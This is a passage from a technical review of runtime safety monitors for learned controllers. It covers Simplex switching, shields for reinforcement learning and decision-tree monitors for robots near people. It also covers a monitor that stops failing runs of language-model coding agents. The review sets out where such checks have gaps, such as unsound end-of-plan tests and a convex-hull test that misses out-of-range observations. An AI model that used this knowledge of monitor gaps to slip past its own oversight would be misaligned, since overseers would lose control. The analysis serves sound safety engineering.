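Suppose a car is travelling at 10 m/s, 28 m from an obstacle, with one second between decisions and brakes that deliver 5 m/s². The learned controller proposes holding the speed for a second, and the fallback adds braking to a stop. The plan needs 20 m, 10 m at constant speed and 10 m of braking, so the decision module accepts it. A second later the gap is 18 m. Holding speed again would require 20 m, so the module rejects the new plan and the car follows the stored one, braking for a second. It is then travelling at 5 m/s with 10.5 m left. Another second at this speed followed by a stop needs only 7.5 m, so the module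 accepts that plan and the learned controller regains control without a separate rule for reverse switching.

The safety proof resembles the induction for classic Simplex. The machine starts with a permanently safe plan. After each command, the rest of that plan is still permanently safe, and the module replaces it only with another permanently safe plan. The machine therefore stays safe even if both controllers are faulty. Sheikhi, Mehmood and colleagues point out in an extended version of the work, *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Multi-Agent CPS*, that engineers should find it much easier to provide one safe plan for the starting state than a controller that is safe from every state the machine might reach.

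A module that rejected every new plan would also satisfy this theorem, so Mehmood and colleagues prove a second result, which they call transparency. The learned controller's commands always reach the machine if every command leaves some safe plan available, the fallback always finds such a plan, and the decision module recognises it. Real fallbacks and checks will often not meet these conditions. A weak fallback causes needless overrides but does not make the machine unsafe.

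### Robots and aircraft crossing a circle

Mehmood and colleagues first tested the design on simulated robots that start around a circle and must reach the opposite side. Both controllers plan by repeatedly solving an optimisation problem, and the researchers limited the calculation steps so that the controllers would sometimes fail. In a run with seven robots, the fallback produced a plan at step 11 that would have made two of them cross paths. The decision module rejected it, and the stored plan moved all seven apart. In a run with 12 robots, the module rejected ten plans, and every robot reached its target. The smallest distance between any two was 1.724 units, just above the minimum of 1.7.

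The check can allow for measurement errors and disturbances by computing every position the robots could reach. For seven robots, this took about two milliseconds on a laptop. But the range of possible positions widens with time because a fixed sequence of commands cannot correct for errors as they appear.

In the second study, simulated F-16s fly towards the centre of a circle. An autopilot that sends each aircraft straight across stands in for the learned controller. The fallback consists of neural networks derived from ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft. Researchers have mostly analysed ACAS Xu with two aircraft, so using it with more is a good test of an unreliable fallback. On their own, the networks let two of three aircraft pass within 175 feet of each other, where anything under 500 feet counts as a near mid-air collision. Black-Box Simplex, with a limit of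 1,500 feet, kept the aircraft at least 1,602 feet apart.

With four aircraft, the networks alone were safe but turned the aircraft far off course, and the closest pair stayed 5,342 feet apart. Black-Box Simplex reduced this distance to 1,600 feet and kept the aircraft much closer to their direct routes. With fifteen aircraft, the networks alone caused a collision, while Black-Box Simplex kept all aircraft at least 1,500.5 feet apart.

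The decision module needs a way to check that a plan will remain safe after its last command. In the aircraft study, it requires every aircraft to be nearly level at the end of the plan and the distance between every pair to have grown for several seconds. This test is sound for aircraft that then fly straight at constant speed, because once the distance between two of them starts growing, it never shrinks again.

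The robot study uses a weaker test, which requires only that the robots' straight-line paths after the last command do not cross. For example, one robot could drive east while another moves slowly north from a point 1 unit north of the first robot's path. Their forward paths never cross, but the first robot passes about 1 unit from the second, much closer than the 1.7-unit limit allows. A module with this test could accept a plan that is not permanently safe, so the safety theorem does not fully cover the robot study, even though the reported runs had no collisions.

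The successful run with 12 robots was also unusual. Sheikhi and colleagues later repeated such crossings many times and found that on average only 8% of the 12 robots reached their targets or came close, and that none did in groups of 13 or more. The decision module would repeatedly switch all the robots to the stored plan, which moved them outwards, and then return control, so the group stayed safe but made no progress.

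The remedy, command blending, can switch only some of the robots to their stored commands. If the new plan fails the check, the decision module switches one robot at a time, rechecking the combined plan after each switch, until the plan passes. In the worst case, every robot returns to the stored plan, which is already known to be safe. With blending, average success rose to 99% for 12 robots and 94% for 13, but it was still only 59% for 16. The extra checks also take more computing time.

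### Extending the recoverable region and repairing the fallback

Adaptive Simplex, the design behind the water-tank example in the previous section, keeps a verified fallback but extends the recoverable region during operation. *An adaptive, provable correct simplex architecture* (Maderbacher, Schupp and colleagues, 2025) adds a way to repair the fallback when such a proof fails.

In an example of the method, a quantity x must stay between −3 and 8. The initial analysis proves only that the fallback is safe from −1 to 2, and a further proof during operation extends the region to 4. When the learned controller then tries to move x to 6, the analysis fails because the original fallback would let x keep rising past 8. The software searches for a patch, a short sequence of commands that leads back to the proven region. Two "down" commands bring x back to 4, so the software adds them to the fallback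 and extends the region to 6. Another repair extends it to 8.

If the software finds neither a proof nor a patch, the existing fallback takes over. Each change keeps the earlier proofs valid, so the region can grow but never loses a state that was already safe.

Maderbacher and colleagues also enforce bounded-liveness properties, which require something to happen before a deadline. The general form is

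G(ψ → F[0,t] φ),

where G means "always" and F[0,t] means "at some time within the next t units". Whenever condition ψ becomes true, φ must become true within time t. For the water tanks, ψ is that the right tank has run low, and φ is that it has refilled.

Whether the system will meet the deadline depends on the time left as well as the water levels, so the software adds a clock to the state. A level that is recoverable with 25 time units left may be unrecoverable with two. The software treats missing the deadline as entering an unsafe state, so it can use the ordinary analysis of recoverable states. When one crude controller never added water, the fallback waited until the last moment when it could still refill the tank in time.

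The larger experiment simulated a car on simplified versions of the Spielberg and Silverstone racetracks. The car had to stay on the track and leave the kerbs within two time units of touching them. Computing the initial region took about 20 minutes, but each extension took less than a second, and an ordinary switching check took about 10 milliseconds. Most extensions happened in the first lap, and the number then settled at around 40 a lap.

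Each proof can cover a single state or a larger area around it. Larger areas need fewer proofs, but more of those proofs fail. In 15,000 control cycles, a small area led to 2,945 extensions and 123 takeovers by the fallback, while an area four times as wide in every direction led to 803 extensions and 268 takeovers.

Repair was much slower, taking 4 hours for ten laps of Spielberg and 18 hours for ten laps of Silverstone, so Maderbacher and colleagues recommend doing it in simulation before deployment. Their model lets the car change speed instantly, which makes stopping a much better fallback than it would be for a real racing car. A model that included braking distances would give a smaller recoverable region.

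### How a shield finds the allowed actions

A Simplex system checks whether one particular fallback could keep the machine safe, while a shield checks whether any sequence of actions could. For the same model and rules, the shield's safe region is therefore at least as large as the recoverable region of any single fallback.

*Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues, 2017) builds a shield by solving a safety game. The agent chooses actions, and the environment chooses what happens next from the outcomes the model allows. The agent wins if it never enters an unsafe state. Because the environment is treated as an opponent, the agent's strategy has to work even if every uncertain event goes badly.

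The software starts with the unsafe states and works backwards. It marks a state as dangerous if, for every action the agent could take, some response from the environment leads to an unsafe or dangerous state. It repeats this until it finds no more dangerous states. The remaining states form the winning region W, and in each of them the shield allows exactly the actions that keep the agent in W whatever the environment does.

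Alshiekh and colleagues use the example of a hot-water tank that holds 100 litres and must never overflow or run dry. Each second, between 0 and 1 litre flows out, and between 1 and 2 litres flow in if the valve is open. After any change, the valve must keep its setting for three seconds. The agent's goal is to save energy.

If the agent opens the valve at 94 litres, the tank could gain 6 litres before the valve may close again, which would fill it to its limit. The shield therefore forbids opening the valve when the tank holds more than 93 litres. Once the valve closes, 3 litres could drain away before it may reopen, so the shield keeps it open until the tank holds at least 4 litres. Both figures follow from the game rather than being written into the rules. The game for this tank has 602 states, and the software computed the shield in less than a second.

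### Offering a list or correcting a choice

Alshiekh and colleagues describe two places to put the shield. A preemptive shield acts before the agent decides, by giving it a list of the allowed actions. The agent still makes the final choice, but its learning algorithm has to be able to accept a restricted list.

A post-posed shield checks each action after the agent chooses it, passing on safe actions unchanged and replacing unsafe ones. Engineers can add it to a finished controller without altering the controller, but they must decide which safe action to substitute. In the basic construction by Alshiekh and colleagues, the choice is arbitrary but fixed. It is better for the agent to rank its preferred actions so that the shield can use the highest-ranked safe one. The review article *Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning* also suggests choosing a safe action similar to the original.

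When a monitor corrects an action, an engineer can later compare the proposed action with the one executed. An agent that chooses from a list of allowed actions never proposes a forbidden one, so the record doesn't show whether it would have chosen one.

### Why a shield blocks no more than its model requires

Alshiekh and colleagues prove that their shield has minimal interference, which in the shielding literature means that it overrides the agent no more than necessary. For any action the shield blocks, they construct an environment that fits both the model and everything observed up to that point. In that environment, taking the action would create a non-zero probability of breaking the safety rule, whatever the agent did afterwards. A shield that has to guarantee safety in every environment the model allows must therefore block the action.

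The result depends on the model. If the water tank's real inflow never exceeds 1.2 litres a second, opening the valve at 95 litres is harmless, because the level cannot pass 98.6 litres in three seconds. The shield still blocks it, because the inflow can reach 2 litres a second in the model. If the real inflow can reach 2.5 litres a second, the shield lets the agent open the valve at 93 litres and the tank may overflow. The proof also doesn't account for probability, so a dangerous outcome with a one-in-a-billion chance is enough to block an action if the model includes it.

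If an event contradicts the model, the shield allows every action from then on. The shield only has to work in environments that match the model, so the game counts such an event as a win for the agent, and every later action leads to a winning state. An engineer should therefore detect these events separately and respond to them, for example by stopping the machine.

### Allowing a small risk

For many machines, no action is safe against every conceivable event. A drone, for example, cannot rule out a collision with another aircraft that behaves very erratically. *Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning* describes shields for such cases that use a probabilistic model, a Markov decision process, instead of an adversarial game.

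The risk of an action is the probability that the machine enters an unsafe state within h steps if it takes that action now and the safest available actions afterwards. Let m_h(s) be the lowest achievable risk from state s. Then

risk_h(s, a) = Σ P(s′ | s, a) · m_{h−1}(s′), and m_h(s) = min over a of risk_h(s, a),

where the sum runs over all possible next states s′. The value of m is 1 in every unsafe state, and m_0 is 0 in every other state. The shield allows action a if risk_h(s, a) ≤ ε, where ε is the highest risk the designer accepts. The software calculates the values for one step, then two, and so on up to h. It uses a limited number of steps because even a very unlikely failure becomes almost certain if the machine runs forever.

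The review illustrates the calculation with a drone on a grid, where columns run from west to east and rows from south to north. Buildings occupy squares 5A and 5B. Suppose the wind has a 5% chance of pushing the drone to the north-east of where it was, and squares 3B and 4B involve no further risk. In square 4A, the drone can go north or east. East leads into a building, so its risk is 1. North leads to 4B with probability 0.95 and into 5B with probability 0.05, so its risk is 0.05. In square 3A, going east leads to 4A with probability 0.95, so its risk is 0.95 × 0.05 = 0.0475, while going north has a risk of 0.

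The shield allows only north in 3A with ε = 0.03, and either direction with ε = 0.05. With ε = 0.048, however, it lets the drone enter 4A, where no action is within the limit. The designer needs a rule for such cases, and the review suggests either taking a predefined action, such as landing, or allowing only the least risky action available.

A shield that limits the risk of each action can still let the risk of the whole mission exceed that limit. The shield calculates each action's risk as if the agent will act as safely as possible afterwards, but the agent may take another risk at the next step. Suppose one action is entirely safe and another has an 8% chance of disaster, and the designer sets ε at 0.1 over four steps. The shield allows the risky action every time, because the agent could act safely afterwards. An agent that takes it four times has a 28% chance of disaster. A shield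 could keep track of the risks already taken, but according to the review, this tends to be conservative and hard to compute.

In the review's own demonstration, a drone delivered a package past buildings in a 5% wind, with h set to 20 steps. Lower values of ε led to fewer collisions during training. With ε = 0, the drone took a long route round the buildings. With ε at 0.03 or 0.05, it flew between them but kept further from the walls than a drone without a shield.

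### Shields that change during operation

The designs so far assume that the model, the safety rules and ε stay fixed. The review suggests that a shield could adjust ε during operation, tightening it when the agent starts to approach unsafe areas and relaxing it as the agent becomes more skilled. This could reduce needless overrides, but if the shield lowers ε from 0.05 to 0.03 while the drone is in square 4A, it removes the only action allowed there. A designer can avoid this by tightening the limit only in states that would still have an allowed action. Relaxing the limit is simpler, but it weakens the guarantee, and the danger from the wind doesn't depend on how well the agent has performed recently.

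A change to the safety rules creates a similar problem. If an operator lowers the water tank's limit from 100 litres to 90 just after the agent has opened the valve at 88, closing the valve at once would break the three-second rule, but leaving it open could raise the level to 94 litres. Software can compute a new shield for such a small model in under a second, but no shield can satisfy both rules from that state. The operator would have to wait until the tank is in the new shield's winning region before introducing the new limit.

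When software learns the model from data, the shield also has to allow for errors in the estimated probabilities. If the wind has not displaced a drone in 60 flights across a square, the simplest estimate of the risk is zero. But if the true probability were 4.9%, 60 flights in a row without displacement would still happen about one time in twenty. A cautious shield would use 4.9% as an upper bound on the risk and forbid the crossing at ε = 0.03. It would take 99 such flights in total to bring the bound below 3%. The shield therefore becomes more permissive as the data accumulate, provided the wind does not change.

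Phan and colleagues write that an earlier method by Fulton and Platzer updates a model during training while preserving its verification, but does not guarantee that the resulting policy is safe. The unsolved problems listed in *Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning* include obtaining a reliable model and keeping guarantees valid in a changing world.

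## How do rule-based monitors predict interference and correct it?

Many Simplex systems decide when to override by computing the states the machine could reach. Di Franco and Bezzo (2020), in *Interpretable Run-Time Monitoring and Replanning for Safe Autonomous Systems Operations*, objected that this reachability analysis can guarantee safety but doesn't explain why a machine is in danger or what it should do differently. A one-line inequality explains why the braking vehicle is in danger, so the objection applies mainly to machines whose reachable states can't be worked out by hand.

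Their alternative trains a decision tree on recorded trajectories to classify the vehicle's situation as safe or unsafe, and the monitor uses the tree's counterfactuals to plan a correction. Di Franco and Bezzo tested this in simulation and on a quadrotor flying among obstacles, with disturbances absent from the training. Peddi and Bezzo then applied the idea to people, who are harder to predict than obstacles because they have their own destinations and may change course when a robot approaches.

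### Recording encounters with people

Peddi and Bezzo recorded the trajectories of people walking between different points at different speeds while a robot drove nearby. The robot did not react to the people during training, so the recordings include interference that a more responsive robot would have avoided. Eight attributes describe each moment of an encounter. The right-hand column gives their values in the paper's worked example.

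| Attribute | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| d_x | Relative position along the robot's usual direction of travel | 1.43 m |
| d_y | Relative position to the side | −4.71 m |
| θ | Relative heading | −81° |
| d | Distance between person and robot | 4.93 m |
| d′ | Rate at which that distance changes | −0.43 m/s |
| v_h | Person's speed | 1.0 m/s |
| v_r | Robot's speed | 0.6 m/s |
| ℓ | Robot's lane, meaning its sideways position rounded to a fixed value | 0 |

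Each recording is also labelled "interfering" or "not interfering". In the simulated recordings, a model makes the people steer away whenever the robot comes closer than a set distance. The label therefore records whether the robot came within that distance, which only approximates whether a real person would have changed course. The threshold would not fit someone who swerves at three metres, or someone who doesn't mind a robot at one.

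### A new tree for each observation

The monitor does not use one large tree for all situations, because recordings of very different encounters would make its answers less accurate and its reasons less relevant. Each time the robot observes a person, the software selects the recordings that resemble the present situation and grows a small tree from those alone. If α is the list of eight attributes just observed and α_s the list in a recording, the software keeps the recording when

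‖α − α_s‖ ≤ Δ.

The designer chooses Δ. A small Δ gives precise answers when the library is rich, but a sparse library needs a larger Δ to give the tree enough examples to learn from. The result also depends on how the designer scales the attributes, since the formula adds up differences in metres, degrees and metres per second. Without scaling, a 10-degree difference in heading would count as much as 10 metres of distance.

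In the worked example, the person is nearly five metres away and the gap is closing at 0.43 m/s. The tree returns "interfering", and the tests on the path to that leaf give the explanation:

interfering because d′ < 0.24 and d_x < 1.76.

This means the gap is growing by less than 0.24 m/s or not at all, and the person is less than 1.76 m ahead along the robot's direction of travel. The path to this leaf does not use the other six attributes, although they helped to select the recordings used to build the tree.

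Each rule separates the recordings near one observation and may fail elsewhere. In a laboratory run, the same method explained a prediction of interference by d′ < 0.21 and d_x > 2.59, so a large d_x counted towards interference, whereas in the earlier rule it counted against it.

The counterfactuals come from the tree's paths to the opposite answer. Peddi and Bezzo list four for this example, one of which is redundant. The one closest to the actual situation requires d′ to be at least −0.45 and below 0.24, which it already is, and d_x to be at least 1.76 and below 1.83. According to the tree, the robot would not have interfered if the person had been 33 cm further ahead.

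### From a reason to a correction

The robot can change only its own speed and lane; it cannot move the person 33 cm or change how fast the person walks. The software therefore grows a second tree that tests only the robot's speed and lane. To build it, the software searches the library again for encounters that match the present one in the other six attributes. These recordings show what happened when the robot met a similar situation at other speeds or in other lanes.

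In the example, the robot was travelling at 0.6 m/s in lane 0. The second tree gives three ways to avoid interference:

- a speed below 0.25 m/s in a lane below 0.5
- a speed below 0.25 m/s in a lane of 0.5 or above
- a speed of at least 0.35 but below 0.45 m/s in any lane

To choose among them, Peddi and Bezzo multiply two measures of how reliable each leaf is. Let q be the share of recordings at a "not interfering" leaf that actually ended in interference. The node error is the share that the leaf gets wrong, which is q. The node risk is the Gini index, which for two classes equals 2q(1 − q). The robot takes the leaf with the smallest product,

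2q²(1 − q).

A leaf normally predicts "not interfering" only when q is below one half, and over that range the product rises with q, so the calculation selects the leaf with the smallest share of interference. The paper's formula for node error differs from its verbal definition because it uses 1 − q, the share the leaf gets right. Taken literally, the formula would select a leaf where 49% of the recordings ended in interference over one where 20% did.

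Under either version, the score doesn't reflect how much evidence supports a correction. A leaf with two recordings, both harmless, gets the same perfect score of zero as a leaf with two hundred harmless recordings.

In the example, the robot chooses the first option, which lets it stay in lane 0 and slow down. In other cases it has to change lane, which it cannot do instantly. The software therefore places an imaginary "ghost" robot where the correction would put the real one, and the real robot moves to catch up with it. Until it does, the monitor makes its predictions for the ghost. Peddi and Bezzo use the ghost for predictions because the training recordings contain no robots in the middle of a correction, but this means the monitor does not assess the real robot's position during the manoeuvre.

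### Several people at once

When several people are nearby, the monitor builds a separate prediction tree for each person so it can explain each prediction separately. But a correction has to suit everyone, since slowing down for one person may put the robot in another's way. The monitor therefore pools the recordings relevant to each person, in roughly equal numbers, and builds a single correction tree from them.

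This tree may have no "not interfering" leaf if the recordings are too sparse or a crowd leaves the robot nowhere to go. The robot then tries random combinations of speed and lane that the local recordings don't contain. If it still finds no solution, it enters a fail-safe mode, moving very slowly and reacting to obstacles as it meets them. Unlike the fallback in a classic Simplex system, this mode is not proven to keep the robot safe.

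### How well it worked

Peddi and Bezzo ran 50 simulated trials in which the robot moved among ten people walking on random paths. The method eliminated interference 72% of the time, and each decision took between 30 and 90 milliseconds. The failures occurred in dense crowds, where the robot was dealing with seven or more people on average. There is no comparable figure for the robot without the monitor, so the trials don't show how much interference the monitor prevented.

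Laboratory tests also used a wheeled robot that had to stay at least 1 m from people. In one run it kept its speed, changed lane, and came no closer than 2.09 m to a person. In another it passed two people at a minimum distance of 1.23 m. A motion-capture system supplied the positions in these runs, but the robot also avoided two people using only its own camera and laser scanner. These individual demonstrations are too few to estimate a failure rate.

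In the most informative laboratory test, the monitor failed. Peddi and Bezzo had removed a large part of the training data, and the robot moved towards the person instead of away. It came within 0.91 m, and the person changed course. The software then added the encounter to its library. On the next run, the robot chose a suitable correction and stayed at least 2.13 m away. One bad encounter is evidently enough for the monitor to fill a gap in its data, but a person has to be exposed to the error first.

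The software adds data when the robot breaches the distance threshold, as it did here, or when an observation falls outside the training data, where the tree's answer is unreliable. To detect the second case, the software computes the convex hull of the local recordings, the smallest convex shape that contains them all. However, the test as printed only compares each attribute separately with its lowest and highest values in the hull, so an observation can pass the test and still lie outside the hull.

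Suppose the library contains slow robots close to people and fast robots far from them, but no fast robots close to people. A fast robot near a person would still pass the test, because its speed and distance are each within the recorded range. Yet the observation may lie well outside the hull. The tree would output an answer and a reason as usual, and the test would not flag either.

### Correcting a hand-built planner

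In this approach, unlike in a Simplex system, the monitor is learned and the planner it corrects need not be. In *An Interpretable Monitoring Framework for Virtual Physics-Based Non-Interfering Robot Social Planning*, Peddi and Bezzo (2022) use a tree-based monitor to correct a planner with no learned components. The planner models the goal as a spring that pulls the robot and nearby people as springs that push it away. This is quick to compute, but the robot can get stuck where the forces cancel out or be pushed far off course.

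This monitor uses five attributes, leaving out the distance, its rate of change and the lane. It corrects only the robot's target speed. Its definition of a bad encounter is wider than before, covering cases where the robot comes too close to a person, makes the person deviate too far, or deviates too far from its own path.

The 2022 version also takes the amount of evidence into account. The software rounds each observation to one of a fixed set of states and counts how many encounters in that state went well or badly. From N encounters, of which N₀ went well and N₁ badly, it computes

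x = (N₀ − N₁)/N · min(1, N/N_l)

and estimates the probability of a good outcome as 1/(1 + e^(−4.5x)). The constant N_l is the number of encounters needed for full confidence. If it is 10, three good encounters out of three give a probability of 0.79, and ten out of ten give 0.99. The software stores only the counts, so the memory it needs does not grow as the robot gains experience.

When several speeds would avoid interference, the robot chooses the one with the highest reward. The reward is a weighted sum of four terms that score how well the robot keeps a safe distance, stays on its own path, leaves people on theirs, and holds its desired speed. In one simulated encounter, the planner alone made a person deviate from their path by 1.76 m. With most of the weight on leaving people undisturbed, the monitor slowed the robot from 0.8 to 0.2 m/s and the person did not deviate. With most of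 the weight on speed, the robot travelled at 0.6 m/s and the person deviated by 0.17 m, within the 1 m limit.

Over ten simulated trials with ten people each, the robot avoided interfering with 89% of the people when its priority was to leave them undisturbed, compared with 64% for the planner alone. This improvement slowed the robot, which took 49% longer than it would have on an empty route. The simulated people used the same spring-like planner as those in the training data, which should make them easier to predict than real pedestrians.

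The later monitor's 89% does not show that it is better than the earlier one, which scored 72%. The 89%, from 2022, is a share of people, while the 72% may be a share of whole trials. If so, the earlier test was harder, because a trial failed if even one person out of ten was disturbed. If each person had an 89% chance of being left undisturbed, and the outcomes were independent, only about 31% of ten-person trials would pass.

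The failures occurred in dense crowds, when more than six people were in range and no speed suited all of them. The robot then defaulted to a very low speed, which gives people more time to avoid it. Peddi and Bezzo acknowledge that interference often occurs when people have to avoid the robot. The low speed therefore reduces the risk of a collision but doesn't achieve the monitor's main purpose.

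In a flight test, a small drone deviated 1.45 m from its path under the planner alone. When the monitor slowed it down, it deviated 0.11 m and arrived two seconds earlier because it no longer took a detour.

### When the diagnosis is uncertain

A decision tree gives a single answer even when an observation is so close to a cut-off that a little sensor noise could have changed the result. Peddi and Bezzo (2023) address this problem in *A Decision Tree-based Monitoring and Recovery Framework for Autonomous Robots*, for a robot that has to diagnose its own faults. The tree compares the robot's actual motion with the motion its controller predicted, and identifies the sensor fault, actuator fault or outside disturbance that best explains the difference. Each known failure has a controller designed for it.

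In a simplified example, the tree diagnoses failure f₀ because x < 48.5 and y > 39.5. The observation is x = 48 and y = 40, only half a unit from both cut-offs, so the software also checks nearby training examples and keeps every failure found among them as a possible diagnosis. It searches a wider area where examples are sparse, because the tree had less training data there. A person who reads the explanation can add or remove diagnoses.

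Reachability analysis then tests each candidate controller against each possible failure. Suppose the tree diagnoses failure 1, but failure 2 is also plausible. Controller 1 would work well under failure 1 but would hit an obstacle under failure 2, while controller 2 would avoid the obstacle in both cases. The robot uses controller 2, even though controller 1 would perform better if the diagnosis is right. If several controllers are safe, the robot initially picks the one with the smallest worst-case deviation.

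This design answers Di Franco and Bezzo's objection by using the tree to supply the reason and reachability analysis to check the response. The check is still weaker than the one in a Simplex proof because it bounds the robot's future positions by the largest deviations seen in training. A larger deviation or an unfamiliar failure could take the robot outside the computed set.

### Fitting an expert's rule to a planner's behaviour

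An expert can also write the general form of the rules, leaving software to fill in only the numbers from data. *Rule-based Shielding for Partially Observable Monte-Carlo Planning* (Mazzi, Castellini and Farinelli, 2021) applies this method to a planner that cannot observe its situation directly. The planner keeps a belief, a set of probabilities over the possible states, and simulates many possible futures before each action. It never writes out a complete policy that an engineer could read or verify.

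The expert might write "go fast only if the probability that the path is clear is at least x", and require x to be at least 0.9. A solver then finds the value of x that meets this requirement and makes the rule match as many recorded decisions as possible. During operation, the monitor removes any action that breaks the fitted rule, and the planner chooses among the rest. If none remain, the system takes a default safe action.

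Mazzi and colleagues call this monitor a shield. It blocks actions that depart from what the expert expects and what the planner usually does, but they do not derive it from a safety game or a risk calculation. Such a departure may be good evidence of a mistake, but it does not establish that the action was dangerous.

The monitor also tolerates beliefs slightly outside the rule, because the expert's template is only approximate. It measures the difference between two beliefs P and Q with the Hellinger distance,

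H(P, Q) = √(½ Σ(√p_i − √q_i)²),

which runs from 0 for identical beliefs to 1 for beliefs with nothing in common. In the experiments, it accepted a belief less than 0.10 from one that satisfied the rule. Mazzi and colleagues give the example of a rule that allows high speed below a 5% risk of collision, where a risk of 5.2% might be acceptable and 40% would not. For a belief with only two outcomes, however, a distance of 0.10 from 5% extends to almost 13%. The tolerance can therefore more than double the limit that a person would read in the rule.

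The monitor was tested on a standard puzzle in which an agent must open one of two doors. Finding the treasure behind one door earns 10 points, and finding the tiger behind the other loses 100. The agent can give up a point to listen, but it hears the tiger behind the wrong door 15% of the time. The expert's rule requires more than 90% confidence before opening a door. An agent that starts from even odds is 85% confident after one sound and 97% confident after two that agree, so it has to listen at least twice.

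The researchers then set one of the planner's parameters wrongly, which made it stop exploring alternatives too early. At the worst setting, the planner's average return over 1,000 runs fell from 3.70 to −4.17. The monitor changed 647 decisions and restored the average return to 3.70, even though the solver had fitted the rule to recordings of the faulty planner. The monitor changed no decisions when the parameter was set correctly.

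In the second test, a robot chose between three speeds on a partly obstructed route, and the monitor had a rule for the highest speed only. When the planner was configured correctly, the monitor intervened in 7 of about 3,500 steps and raised the average return by 5%. At the worst setting it intervened 171 times, but the improvement was not statistically significant because the planner also chose poorly at the lower speeds, which no rule covered. Both tests injected random errors. If a planner made the same mistake consistently, the mistake would appear throughout the recordings, and the threshold fitted to them could reproduce it wherever the expert's requirements allowed it.

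### Translating written safety rules

In a laboratory, many of the rules already exist in manuals and chemical safety sheets. *LabGuard* (Yang, Ji and colleagues, 2026) uses a language model to translate them into rules that a robot's monitor can check. Each translated rule records the hazard type, the substances, the condition to test, the actions the rule applies to, the severity and the response. For example, a warning against mixing hydrochloric acid with sodium hypochlorite becomes a check that runs before the robot pours, transfers or mixes. If the destination already contains the incompatible substance, the monitor blocks the action. It can pass or modify other actions.

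A reviewer can trace an override back to a sentence in a manual, but that sentence explains the override correctly only if the translation preserved its meaning. Preserving the meaning was the hardest part. On rules from sources absent from the training data, the best translator identified the relevant actions fairly well (79.4 out of 100) but exactly reproduced the condition to test in only 23.1% of cases. The exact-match score somewhat understates the translator's accuracy, since different wordings can express the same condition.

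The main reported result is that unsafe events fell from 39.5% when an untrained base model translated the rules to 23.8% with the full system. The robots had monitors in both cases, so the difference measures the benefit of better translation, not of having a monitor.

A separate test replayed 70 unsafe scenarios and 30 safe ones. Monitors built from the best translations caught 41 of the unsafe scenarios, or 59%. Monitors built from perfect, human-checked translations caught 54, so better translation could have helped catch at most 13 more. The remaining 16 required new kinds of monitor because they involved hazards, such as reactions that release heat, for which the system had no check. Even the monitors built from perfect translations raised 4 false alarms among the 30 safe scenarios.

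Yang and colleagues also attached the monitors to a controller trained by imitation in a simulated laboratory. The monitors intervened in at most 0.5% of steps and did not reduce task success. In a pouring task designed to provoke unsafe behaviour, success rose from 10% to 40% and violations fell from 2.8 to 0.6 per attempt. All the tests took place in simulation.

### Learning rules with a limit on false alarms

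None of these methods limits in advance how often the monitor will intervene needlessly. In *Learn then Bet*, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026) try to set such a limit for software agents, which are language models that carry out long tasks by calling tools. Their monitor can stop a run that seems likely to fail. It learns readable rules from completed runs, such as "a tool call failed and the agent had tried the same action before", and signals at any step where at least one rule is true.

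A single signal proves little, because successful runs also contain failed calls and repetitions. The monitor therefore accumulates evidence in the manner of a gambler who bets that the signals are too frequent for a successful run. Let X_s be 1 if the monitor gives a signal at step s and 0 otherwise. The evidence after t steps is

E_t = product over s = 1, …, t of e^(λX_s) / (1 − p₀ + p₀e^λ),

where p₀ is a reference rate of signals and λ is the size of the bet. The monitor stops the run when E_t reaches 1/α.

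In the experiment, p₀ was 0.78, λ was about 0.328 and α was 0.01. Each step with a signal multiplies the evidence by about 1.066, and each step without one multiplies it by 0.768. It takes 73 signals in a row to reach the threshold of 100, and a single step without a signal cancels about four signals. A stop therefore results from a long pattern of signals, which no individual rule describes.

In the simplest version of the guarantee, if the average expected rate of signals stays at or below p₀ in all but a fraction ε₀ of successful runs, the probability of stopping a successful run is at most α + ε₀. A monitor learned from a limited number of runs needs further allowances, and Chen and colleagues prove bounds for this case under two main assumptions. Future runs must resemble past ones, so that their order carries no information, and removing one run from the training data must usually have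 little effect on the monitor's behaviour. A new version of the agent or a different kind of task could break the first assumption.

They tested the method on a small coding agent with 300 software-repair tasks, 180 for training and 120 for evaluation. The search considered 5,356 possible conditions and produced seven rules that together used ten of them. In the evaluation, the monitor stopped 29 of the 98 runs that would have failed and 3 of the 22 that would have succeeded. This saved 34% of the tokens, the units of text the model processes. The success rate was 21.6% among the runs that continued, compared with 18.3% among all 120 runs without the monitor.

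The false-alarm rate was 13.6%, compared with 11% expected in the simplest case for α = 0.01 and ε₀ = 0.1. This difference means little because there were only 22 successful runs, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 3% to 35%. The monitor also missed 70% of the failures. Chen and colleagues chose settings that tolerated many misses, which may be reasonable when a missed failure wastes computing time, but would not be when it could let a robot hit someone.

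## What does each design guarantee, and what does it cost?

Simplex systems, shields and rule-based monitors need different things in advance and offer different kinds of assurance.

| | Simplex switching | Shield | Rule-based monitor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Needed beforehand | A model of the machine, limits on disturbances, and a verified fallback (Black-Box Simplex needs only one safe starting plan) | A model of the machine and its surroundings, with probabilities if the designer accepts some risk | Recordings of similar situations with known outcomes |
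| Guarantee | Proof under the model | Proof under the model, or a probability under the model | Measured success rate, or in some designs a statistical bound on false alarms |
| Action on override | Hands control to the fallback or follows a stored plan | Blocks or replaces one action | Changes speed or lane, blocks an action, or stops the run |
| Computing cost | Mostly before operation, except in Black-Box Simplex | Grows steeply with the size of the model and the number of steps ahead | Low (30 to 90 ms per decision for the robot among pedestrians) |
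| When no safe action exists | Cannot happen while the assumptions hold; otherwise the fallback acts without a guarantee | Takes the least risky action or a predefined one | Tries new speeds and lanes, then drives very slowly |

### Computing time and the lack of a safe action

Computing a shield in advance requires an exhaustive analysis. *Online Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* (2022) avoids this by using the time between two decisions to analyse only the situations the agent could face next. In a test on the video game Snake, *Online Shielding for Stochastic Systems* (2020) reports that an agent won about 96% of its games with such a shield and 54% without one. Computing time grows exponentially with the number of steps the shield looks ahead. At close to 30 steps, the worst cases take minutes, which might suit a factory robot whose tasks also take minutes but would be too slow for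 a car.

Black-Box Simplex also does most of its computation during operation. In the F-16 study, Mehmood and colleagues simulated one aircraft about 55 times faster than real time on a laptop. At that speed, simulating a one-minute plan for 15 aircraft one after another would take about 16 seconds, but the system makes a decision every two seconds. If a check is late, the aircraft follow the stored plan, so slow computation reduces performance but not safety.

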